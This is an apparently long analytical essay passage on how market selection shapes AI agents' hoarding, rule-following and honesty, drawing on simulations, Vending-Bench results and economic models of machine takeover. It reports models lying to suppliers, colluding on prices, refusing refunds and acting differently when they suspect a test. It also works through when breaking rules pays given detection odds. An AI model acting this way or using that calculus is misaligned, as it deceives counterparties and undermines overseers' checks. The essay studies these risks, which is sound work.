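- **Public goods:** each player keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk:** contributing costs one unit, and everybody receives two units if at least half the players contribute.
- **Common pool:** each player takes a modest share or a double share of a stock that regrows, and heavy use can destroy the stock for good.

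A user who compares notes with a randomly chosen peer switches to the peer's setup with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The gap is the peer's earnings minus the user's own, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. With a gap of 0.1, the poorer user switches 52.5% of the time and the richer one 47.5%. Even this small difference, if it lasted, would take a setup from half the population to 99% in roughly 90 generations, leaving aside chance and mutation. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations. In each one, a user's model had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and the attitude had the same chance.

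The table gives the most common setup at the end, averaged over 100 runs, and the players' total earnings on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4: most common setup | Total earnings | Groups of 64: most common setup | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Gemini, selfish (27%) | 65% | GPT, selfish (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | GPT, selfish (38%) | 57% | GPT, selfish (80%) | 23% |
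| Common pool | Gemini, collective (43%) | 91% | Claude, selfish (38%) | 15% |

The public goods game shows why large groups did so badly. A player who puts a dollar into the pot gets back 50 cents in a group of four but only about 3 cents in a group of 64. Collective players are also more likely to be grouped mostly with each other when groups are small. If half of all users are collective, a collective player has a one in eight chance of having only collective partners in a group of four, and practically no chance in a group of 64. An all-collective group earns well, and others copy its members.

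Of the three games, this one is closest to the question of retention, because players choose whether to keep a unit or share it. Within any group, a player who keeps the unit ends the round one unit ahead of a player who shares. Keepers therefore spread, even though each player earns only one unit per round in a group of keepers, compared with two in a group of sharers. The agents that gain most relative to their neighbours can take over while everyone's gains shrink. Earnings don't carry over from one game to the next, so they can't compound, and the spread of keepers doesn't show how much wealth agents would build up.

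The results held when users played sixteen games per generation instead of four. When users responded more strongly to differences in earnings, collective setups generally became even rarer. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, both of which would make real users slower to change setups. It also leaves out any way to recognise a partner who behaved badly before.

In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, summarised by Pilgrim and colleagues, language-model agents played a game in which one player can give up resources to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the half with the most resources survived and passed advice to the newcomers. Among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both giving and earnings rose. Giving declined among agents built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Mutation bias might account for some of this,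 since the experiment had no neutral condition. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that selecting for wealth always selects for hoarding.

### Dots and Muse

Since September 2026, people have been able to choose among agents that spend real money for them. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that takes the initiative in helping people meet their goals. According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (2026), Muse does all three for its users and runs on a separate virtual machine for each of them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, later that month. Bonifacic reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) that a user would soon be able to control several Dots at once, which would make it easy to compare them and keep the best.

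These agents direct money without owning any. Software is not a legal person in the United States, so it can't hold property or owe a debt. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how a Dot pays. The agent has no balance that could grow, and instead receives a payment token that stands in for the number of the user's own Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The cardholder then owes the card issuer and keeps the card's usual protections in eligible disputes.

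Several parties can cut off an agent's spending. The user can refuse a purchase or cancel the card, the card issuer can decline the payment, and OpenAI can withdraw the wallet. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers and service providers already ban agents. A user's refusal affects only that user's agents, and only OpenAI, as the developer, can change the terms for every Dot at once.

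OpenAI also intends to loosen these restrictions. It expects users to delegate more over time, and Steele describes the eventual goal as giving the agents more control. A Dot that could buy groceries without asking would still own nothing, but it would direct more spending. This counts as accumulation here because the term includes decision authority. It would not necessarily involve selection, because OpenAI could grant the new authority to all Dots at once, regardless of what each had done.

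Selection is easier to see between products. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people had used Muse by October, and that demand was so high that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. This resembles the marketing manager giving a successful agent a bigger budget, but for a whole product. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A version of Muse that completes more purchases would then bring in more money than one that often talks its user out of buying, so Meta would have a reason to keep the first.

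Such a fee rewards turnover, though, and an agent can handle a lot of turnover without keeping any of it. Users seem to care about other things. Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, tested the agent for a few days and found very little to learn before using it. If people choose personal agents because they are easy to use, the agents' spread will have little to do with the resources they hold. Access may be the exception, since an agent with access to a user's email, calendar and card can do more than one with access to only the calendar.

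### Tests scored by bank balance

Businesses that want an agent to make money have more reason to look at its balance, as one well-known test does. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers on the internet, haggles by email, sets prices and pays a location fee of $2 a day. If it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the test ends early. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

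This kind of score rewards agents by design for keeping money. If an agent could pay its owner a dividend in July, every dollar paid would lower its score in December. An owner choosing from the leaderboard would therefore see only agents that had kept everything they earned, and would not learn how those agents behave when they are supposed to pay money out.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from September and describes how the models behaved. Some of the misconduct occurred in the Arena version of the test, where several models run machines at the same location and each is scored separately.

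| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
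| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Some of the lies saved money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying soft drinks at $1.35 each. It told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose, so honest memory errors aren't counted.

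Yet the model with the highest balance was the one that never lied, and Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5.5, made much less than Sol. Five models are too few to establish a relationship between misconduct and profit, but they do show that an agent can rank first honestly, and the argument about rule-abiding agents depends on that possibility.

A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra is only $381 ahead on a single machine, well within the variation between runs. For the price of one Astra, an owner could run seven copies of Sol and, given seven equally good locations, finish with about $101,000 instead of $15,515. Most owners with many machines would choose Sol for its low cost, and its lies to suppliers would spread with it. This would happen even if the low cost and the lying have no common cause, and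 nothing in the results suggests that they have one.

A ranking can also mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger and more recent model, came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of an exam. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and bargained weakly. An owner who relied on the score might drop an agent that would trade more boldly with real suppliers, or keep one that would behave worse when it no longer suspected a test.

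Real shops have been less profitable. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By Anthropic's account, the shop lost money in its first phase, partly because the model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A second phase, with newer models and stricter procedures, largely eliminated the weekly losses. The operators had good reason to want fewer discounts, but the discounts also passed money to people, and they were among the first things cut once the shop had to make a profit.

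Misconduct brought no profit in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. The experiment cost about $2,800 in fees for running the models and $360 in purchases. The seven models earned nothing, so anyone selecting for revenue would have had no reason to copy any of them.

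Which agent an owner keeps can depend on when the owner compares them, as the fifteen businesses that lost money in the December 2026 test show. According to Andon Labs's figures, the five that Anthropic's model ran made eleven of the twelve sales and lost an average of $203, while Google's five made the other sale and lost an average of $256. OpenAI's five ranked first without selling anything, and Faisal reports that they had spent just $65 each on advertising. Finding customers usually costs money before it brings any in, and the test lasted 77 hours. An owner who kept only the top-ranked model at that point would have dropped Anthropic's, which had made nearly all the sales.

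## A market in which machines make machines

An owner who compares agents by their results can be misled by luck or by a test that ends too soon. Prices might be a better guide because they reflect what many buyers know. If some agents produce little that people want, buyers should pay less for them and firms should stop running them. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, examined this idea in a model economy where machines build their own replacements. They found that prices can protect people when buyers can read the machines' software exactly, but if buyers are even slightly uncertain about the software, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume.

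### Firms, machines and electricity

Each firm in the model owns one machine, which turns electricity into new machines or consumption goods. The machine's software is a single number, *h*, which is how many new machines it makes before it starts making consumption goods. Every new machine carries a copy of the software from the machine that built it. Machines last one period, so each has to make one replacement to keep the number of machines constant.

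People own the firms and the electricity, and spend their income from both on consumption goods. A firm decides only how much electricity to give its machine. It can unplug the machine, an assumption Ely and Szentes regard as the best case for humans, but it can't change the software.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose an economy has 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units of it makes 4e/(1 + e) units of output. With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and makes two units of output. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other. They consume 100 units in total, the most this economy can give them. With 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes one unit of output, which has to go into replacing the machine. People then consume nothing, even though total output has risen from 200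 to 300 units.

In the first outcome, a machine, a unit of goods and a unit of electricity each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its power, then sells the replacement and the goods for 2. It breaks even, as competing firms do in this kind of model. At these prices, it has no reason to prefer making goods to making machines.

### When buyers can read the software

Suppose a copying error creates a few machines with an h of 1.2. Each makes 1.2 machines but only 0.8 units of goods per unit of electricity. Ely and Szentes call an outcome stable if no small group of deviant machines like these can outgrow the ordinary ones.

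If buyers can see every machine's h, each kind can have its own price. Suppose machines with an h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm that runs one earns 0.8 from its goods and pays 1 for electricity, so it saves money by unplugging the machine. An unplugged machine makes no copies, so its line ends. Ely and Szentes use this argument to prove their first theorem, that the efficient outcome can be stable when software is transparent.

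The theorem shows that protective prices exist, but not that a market would arrive at them. If the deviant machines sold for the same price as ordinary ones, the firm would earn 0.8 from goods and 1.2 from machines. It would break even and keep the machine running, so machines of that kind would multiply. Ely and Szentes point out that these prices are also consistent with equilibrium, though an unstable one. A buyer who expects to resell an overproducing machine's copies at full price would pay full price for the machine, while a buyer who expects to be unable to sell them would pay nothing. A small discount wouldn't make firms switch these machines off. If the copies sold for 0.9 each, a firm that already had a machine would take in 1.88 and pay 1 for electricity, so it would keep the machine running. Switching it off would save money only if the price of a copy fell below about 0.17.

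### When buyers see only a noisy reading

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. A machine with an h of 1.2 then leaves 1.2 times as many descendants as an ordinary machine. The second theorem is that the efficient outcome is therefore unstable, and the stable outcome is the one in which machines make only machines. No deviant can spread there because each machine has just enough electricity to make one copy, whatever its software.

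Ely and Szentes consider a third case more realistic, in which buyers can't read the software but get an estimate of how many machines a machine's maker produced. The estimate can be off by up to a in either direction. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their estimates fall between 1 − a and 1 + a, and all machines with estimates in that range sell for the same price. An estimate above 1 + a proves that the maker overproduces.

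To be safe, Ely and Szentes assume the worst for the overproducer, which is that buyers destroy all its copies whenever its reading gives it away. Even then, its growth per generation is at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(1 + a − h) is the probability that the reading stays inside the normal range. To find out whether a small increase in h pays, they differentiate this expression and get their Equation 9:

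G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the likelihood of an error of a given size. The first term is the extra reproduction from a slightly higher h, and the second is the reproduction lost to detection. When h is 1, the first term equals 1, because an ordinary machine's reading never leaves the normal range. The second term equals 0, because the likelihood of an error falls to zero at the limit. A small enough step toward self-promotion therefore adds more reproduction than detection takes away, however narrow the range of error.

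An example with numbers, which again are not from the paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. If errors run up to 10% in either direction, and their likelihood falls linearly from zero error to that limit, the chance of detection is 50 × (h − 1)² for overproduction up to 10%.

| Machines made (h) | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 1.000 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
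| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.550 |

Doubling the overproduction doubles a machine's gain but quadruples its risk of detection, so the market removes machines that overproduce heavily but misses those that do so only slightly. More accurate readings reduce the amount of overproduction that can go unpunished, but not to zero. If errors never exceed 1%, a machine that makes 1.01 copies has a 50% chance of detection and its line dies out, but the number of machines that make 1.0001 copies still grows by about 0.005% a generation.

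It follows that, unless software is perfectly transparent, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which machines make only machines (the third theorem). People still own all the electricity and machines, but the prices of both fall to zero because neither helps anyone make anything people can use.

### Where the rules come in

No machine in this economy steals, lies or breaks a contract, so a stricter law against fraud would change nothing. Firms buy machines at the going price, pay their electricity bills and legally maximise profit. The machines own no property, but their software directs a growing share of output, h, into making more machines. This share plays the same role as the retention rate did for the saver and the spender. The saver's owner eventually received larger payouts than the spender's owner, but in this model the owners' payouts shrink to nothing because the machines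 compete for a fixed supply of power.

The machines count as rule-abiding partly because nobody has told them what to make. If a firm's instructions called for one replacement and then consumption goods, a machine that made 1.01 replacements would be disobeying its operator. The operator would have trouble proving this, though, because a reading that can be off by 10% can't distinguish 1.01 from 1.00.

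### Testing the assumptions

The conclusion is extreme, and some of it comes from assumptions that real AI markets need not satisfy.

Ely and Szentes compare equilibria and don't model the path between them. In the illustration with 10% errors, if one machine in 10,000 makes 1.01 copies, such machines would take about 1,900 generations to become half of the population at the growth rate in the table. With 1% errors, machines that make 1.0001 copies would take about 184,000 generations. If a generation lasts a month, these are roughly 155 years and 15,000 years. Both are upper limits, because the growth rates assume that buyers treat these machines as harshly as possible, but an upper limit of 15,000 years doesn't make the warning urgent.

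Each takeover also reduces people's consumption only slightly. In the illustration, people would consume 99 units instead of 100 if every machine made 1.01 copies and firms scrapped the surplus, and about 34 units if every machine made two copies. Consumption reaches zero only after a long series of copying errors in the same direction, each of which has to spread. Ely and Szentes say that free scrapping would leave their analysis qualitatively unchanged, and that seems right about where the process ends.

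The proof depends on extreme errors being vanishingly rare. If every error up to 10% were equally likely, the 1.01 machine would have a 5% chance of detection and leave only 0.96 descendants, and no other overproducer would more than replace itself. So the claim that any opacity is fatal is too strong. But most measurement errors do tail off gradually, which supports Ely and Szentes's assumption.

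*Memory.* Buyers in the model see only one reading, from the machine's immediate maker. A firm that kept records of a machine's whole family could average the family's readings. With the table's 10% errors, about 70 readings would place a 1% overproducer two standard errors above normal, enough to justify a closer look. Detecting smaller deviations takes more readings, but a spreading family supplies more. AI developers already know which model an agent runs on, so they could pool evidence this way much more easily than a buyer of anonymous machines.

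*Clean copies.* The model assumes that people can't modify software and that every machine inherits its maker's errors. This seems to be its weakest assumption when applied to today's AI, because a real developer can keep the original version and install it on new hardware, so copying errors don't accumulate. The assumption would become more realistic if each generation of AI trained the next and no one could tell which earlier version was free of a given fault.

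Inspection in the model counts new machines and ignores consumption goods. In the machine-only outcome every machine makes exactly one machine, so the readings are the same as in the efficient outcome, even though no consumption goods are made. An owner would notice the missing goods, but too late to help in the model, because by then every machine runs software that puts all its output into machines and nobody can write a replacement. But an owner who watched the supply of goods would have had a long time to react before that point.

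A regulator could stop the drift by setting a stricter limit than buyers do. Buyers reject only machines whose makers certainly overproduce. This is sensible for a single buyer, because when deviants are rare, a maker with a reading of 1.097 is almost certainly ordinary, and throwing away its machines would be a waste. If the regulator had firms scrap all machines whose maker's reading exceeded 1.095, then under the error pattern in the table, the fastest-growing software would be the kind that makes about 1.005 machines. It would lose just enough of them to the regulator to keep its numbers constant, so the drift would stop there, after reducing people's consumption by about half a percent. No firm would adopt this limit alone, because it would lose the machines it scrapped while everyone shared the benefit.

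*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds the same problem among people who evaluate AI.

 

Checking a system takes effort, but the benefits of better AI go to people who did no checking, so selection favours people who leave the checking to others. In other respects, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about imperfect judgement. The AI systems it describes sometimes fail together because they share software and infrastructure, and humans help to restore them. If people restore helpful systems more reliably than unhelpful ones, selection favours some helpful behaviour, as long as people's accuracy in telling the two apart stays above a threshold and the systems can't easily restore themselves. A few mistakes are therefore tolerable, though selection may favour less help than humans need to survive.

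Machines compete with people because the supply of electricity is fixed. If it grew quickly, the number of machines and the supply of goods could both rise for a time, although software that made more machines would still spread. Ely and Szentes reduce software to one number, and argue that more complex behaviour would only give deviant machines more ways to invade. But it would also give inspectors more to look at.

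The economist Tyler Cowen suggested other changes in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 Marginal Revolution post about an earlier draft. He welcomed having a model of such claims at last, then proposed dropping constant returns to scale so that rising costs would slow the machines' reproduction. But the economy as a whole already has rising costs, because more machines must share the same power. To stop a takeover, the extra costs would have to fall specifically on overproducers. Cowen also proposed richer contracts between humans and machines than destroying deviants on detection. Such contracts might work on an agent that responds to rewards, but this model represents software as a fixed number, so it can't respond to them. Finally, he suggested considering deviants that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people, in which case consumption need not collapse.

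In a later model, the damage depends on how much work goes unverified. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe agents whose work passes every automated test yet fails to do what people wanted. This work uses up resources that could have gone to consumption or investment. They calculate its volume by multiplying the agents' total labour by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree of misalignment. For example, if people verify 80% of the work and alignment is 90%, the loss is 2% of the agents' labour. Bad work doesn't automatically make more of itself, as an overproducing machine does, but the loss can grow as verification falls behind. Catalini and colleagues expect it to stay bounded if investment in verification keeps pace.

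### An economy without human customers

Machines that make only machines can still have customers, because a machine that buys electricity is itself a customer. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, rejects the common objection that such machines must eventually go out of business for lack of customers. He treats people and machines alike as entities that absorb resources, supply labour and grow in number or ability depending on how much they absorb. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

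In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) adds a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and asks which combinations of people and machines it can support. Machines can increase the number of people the resource supports only if they are productive enough. In his simplest example, if the fixed resource earns a third of total output, a machine must produce at least 1.5 times as much per unit of upkeep as a person does. At the other extreme, an economy can function with machines producing solely for machines.

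If machine productivity keeps growing, Korinek concludes, human wages and the human population tend toward zero, with three exceptions:

- Machines have no property rights, and humans keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that go into human consumption goods.
- Machines depend on some good that only human labour can help to make.

The decline doesn't require force. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, slides from later in 2018, Korinek notes that machines could gain control of resources under existing property rights by being more productive or more patient. His policy options include a guaranteed subsistence income and property that only humans may hold.

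Ely and Szentes's model casts doubt on the first exception, because its machines have no property rights and people still end up with nothing. Korinek's human owners limit machines to their upkeep, but the owners in Ely and Szentes's model can't see or set how much of their machines' output goes into making more machines. Legally owning the machines therefore protects people only if they also control how that output is divided.

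A tax could supply some of this control. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, imagine an AI entity that owns all capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. The government taxes the capital and gives the revenue to people. In their basic version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%, and people's consumption then grows along with the AI's capital. The model has no fixed resource to compete for, and the government can always collect the tax, so it leaves out both difficulties that Ely and Szentes study. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, instead removes human control altogether and leaves the agents to police one another.

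Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, describes a similar economy, without equations. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the company stops supplying families with car batteries and instead sells batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. In the purest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other indefinitely, whether or not anyone else wants either product.

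Alexander then argues against his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on, so every firm should serve human demand directly or indirectly. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop of companies that sell only to each other. People should also remain the "stockholders of last resort", because someone had to fund the first company in any chain. He thinks humans could drop out only by accident, perhaps because each of a hundred layers of firms departs slightly from what the layer below it wants.

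Ely and Szentes's model contains just such an accident. A small copying error starts the process, and small departures from what people want add up while people remain the stockholders. This answers Alexander's doubt about how a closed loop could arise without a backer, at least for an economy where nobody can restore the original software. His doubt about timing remains. He writes, "I don't think the future will be like this," because he expects superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy has time to form.

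## Whether rule-following survives the same selection

The analysis so far assumes that agents obey the rules. But willingness to break a rule can vary between agents and pass to their copies, just as a retention rate can. If rule-breakers earn more and owners copy the top earners, rule-abiding agents will become rare no matter how much they save.

Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents open-ended goals with limits attached. A careful company tells its agent to "never break the law", while a less responsible one says "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that the second agent will generally do better because it has more options. It may seldom break the law, but it can whenever doing so would be useful and nobody would notice. An even looser instruction would let the agent risk getting caught whenever the fine is smaller than the profit.

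The option to break rules can't hurt an agent that uses it only when it benefits from doing so. But an agent with the looser instruction has to estimate its chances of getting caught, and if it is overconfident, it may do worse than an agent that never breaks rules. Whether Hendrycks is right therefore depends on how often violators get caught and how much they lose as a result.

### When a violation pays

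Suppose an agent that obeys the law grows by 5% a period. Breaking the law adds three percentage points, so a violator that escapes detection grows by 8%. A violator that inspectors catch ends the period with half of what it had at the start. If p is the chance of detection in each period, expected log growth is:

- obeying: ln 1.05 ≈ 0.0488
- violating: (1 − p) × ln 1.08 + p × ln 0.5 ≈ 0.0770 − 0.7701p

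The two are equal when p is 0.0282 / 0.7701, or about 3.7%. If inspectors catch a violator more than about once every 27 periods, obeying the law produces faster growth in the long run. At a detection rate of 2%, the violator would typically grow by 6.3% a period and pull ahead. At 10%, it would not grow at all.

The threshold depends heavily on the penalty. If getting caught costs a tenth of the agent's holdings instead of half, violation pays until detection reaches about 15%. Many fines are fixed sums, so they take a smaller share of an agent's holdings as it accumulates more. A $50,000 fine takes half the holdings of an agent with $100,000 but only 5% from an agent with $1 million, and the larger agent would gain by breaking the law unless detection exceeded 22%. An agent that grew large lawfully may therefore reach a size at which the law no longer deters it.

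An owner with thousands of violating agents can also profit from violations at a higher detection rate than a single agent can. If inspectors catch the agents independently and the owner evens out their budgets every period, the owner's total grows at the average rate, and violation remains profitable until the detection rate reaches 5.2%. The advantage disappears if the agents run on the same model and one investigation exposes them all, because they then all lose half their holdings at once.

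An agent that is shut down loses everything, so its log growth is minus infinity, and any chance of detection, however small, makes repeated violation a losing policy for a single agent. A population, though, can survive the loss of some members. If inspectors shut down only the agents they catch, and the rest multiply by 1.08, violators still outgrow lawful agents as long as detection stays below 2.8%. If inspectors withdraw every copy of a version after catching one, the version becomes less likely to survive as it spreads. With 1,000 copies that each face a one-in-1,000 chance of detection, it has only a 37% chance of lasting a single period.

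### Rewards that fall on every copy at once

*Alignment by Socialization*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, centers on the difference between punishing one copy of an agent and punishing all of them. The paper uses an evolutionary framework that Brennan and Lo published in 2011. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. The environment then rewards one of the two. Copies that took the rewarded action each leave m successors, and the others leave none.

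Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, on average the fifth. To find the mix that grows fastest, let f be the share of copies that choose the task.

1. When the environment rewards the task, the lineage's size is multiplied by m × f. When it rewards conduct, the size is multiplied by m × (1 − f).
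2. Average log growth is therefore ln m + 0.8 × ln f + 0.2 × ln(1 − f).
3. The slope of this expression is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when f is 0.8.

The fastest-growing lineage thus has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% observe the rule. Each copy earns a reward 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than a copy that always chooses the task. A lineage with any other mix falls behind at a rate equal to the relative entropy between the environment's frequencies and its own, the same measure of error as in Blume and Easley's survival index.

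In this model, selection preserves only as much good conduct as the environment rewards. A lineage that always follows the rule dies out in the first generation that rewards the task, usually at once. Strict compliance grows fastest only where breaking the rule never brings a reward.

The result also holds only if all copies face the same outcome. If each copy answers to its own customer, good and bad outcomes average out across the lineage, and a lineage in which every copy always chooses the task grows fastest. If the outcome is shared in only half of the generations, the best mix is 88% task and 12% conduct. Complaints from individual customers would therefore do less to preserve good conduct than a regulator or scandal that affects every copy at once.

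Training can also weaken rule-following, even when no one copies a less scrupulous rival. Brennan, Lo and Zhao consider an agent that learns by counting how often each action has earned a reward. They first let it learn among people who never reward breaking a certain rule, then move it to a test environment that rewards only task completion. After 100 lessons in favour of the rule, it takes 100 lessons against it before the agent breaks the rule half the time. But if an evaluator checks one decision per lesson, the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 12 lessons. With 1,000 early lessons in favour of the rule, the agent takes 1,000 lessons to reach the halfway point, but the first violation is still likely within 37.

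Rule-following is more fragile in an agent that forgets. If each new lesson moves the agent a tenth of the way toward the latest outcome, seven lessons are enough to reverse its conduct, however long it trained before. Brennan, Lo and Zhao found a similar pattern in small neural networks they trained to predict which action would earn a reward. Networks that kept rehearsing their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only lessons in each situation, while those that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. The paper proposes an equivalent experiment on a language model, but nobody has run it yet. The result would matter to any firm that keeps training its agents on sales figures alone.

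A fixed prohibition can't weaken like this. It is the only policy in the model that is certain to avoid a violation, which matters if one violation can end the whole deployment. With 100 copies running, even an agent that starts with the equivalent of 10,000 lessons in favour of the rule has only a 25% chance of getting through 139 encounters with the situation without a violation. But if the prohibition is wrong, and people in fact reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a lineage that never takes it lasts 20 encounters on average. In practice, this favours building in rules that are clear and that owners never want broken, and there may be fewer of these than the number of written laws suggests.

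### What competition did to conduct in experiments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. Given a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, a model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post. Twenty simulated people with different personalities commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing, and GPT-4o checked the results for misconduct.

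The table shows the effects of text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeds 50%, and the last two columns give the share of messages with misconduct.

| Task and misconduct | Model | Gain (points) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
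| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across five kinds of misconduct and two models, nine of the ten rates rose under both training methods. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell. The models had instructions to stay truthful, so many of these messages broke an operator's rule, and some may have broken the law. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. El and Zou note that such a claim could count as deceptive under US consumer protection law.

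The changes were mostly small in absolute terms. The headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing, for Llama, amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. It's unclear how much of the rise the audience caused. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its win rate barely moved, so the extra misrepresentation wasn't winning customers. El and Zou mainly compare the trained models with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of further training in general. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the sales gains were not just an artefact of simulated buyers.

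Agents made false claims far more often when they competed for contracts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for the same job. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client agent chose the winner from the bidders' public statements alone, and an auditor with access to the profiles counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both client and auditor. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions.

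One such revision helped all six models win. When the agents hadn't been told they could deceive, GPT-5 went from winning 6% of its bids to 48%, and Qwen3-Max from 8% to 44%. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a deception rose from 64% to 78%. Competition made the lying more frequent and more effective, but the models were already lying before any revision. Between 84% and 94% of sessions included at least one falsehood beforehand, and between 90% and 98% did afterwards.

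Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise their instructions toward honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every bid, but about 40% of its turns were still deceptive. That share was smaller than for agents that revised freely, but Gemini made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for those agents. Strategies that agents developed when encouraged to deceive transferred better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine with these strategies, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67% of the time. That was still well above the 11% to 22% that agents won without any revision.

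Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and the bidders didn't reproduce. The setting also favours liars, because the client never sees the finished work and no bidder carries a reputation from one contract to the next, a limit that Ying and colleagues acknowledge. In the terms of the earlier example, the detection rate is zero, and nobody disputes that violations are profitable when detection is impossible. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents, and warns of the risk of training agents to maximise financial gain.

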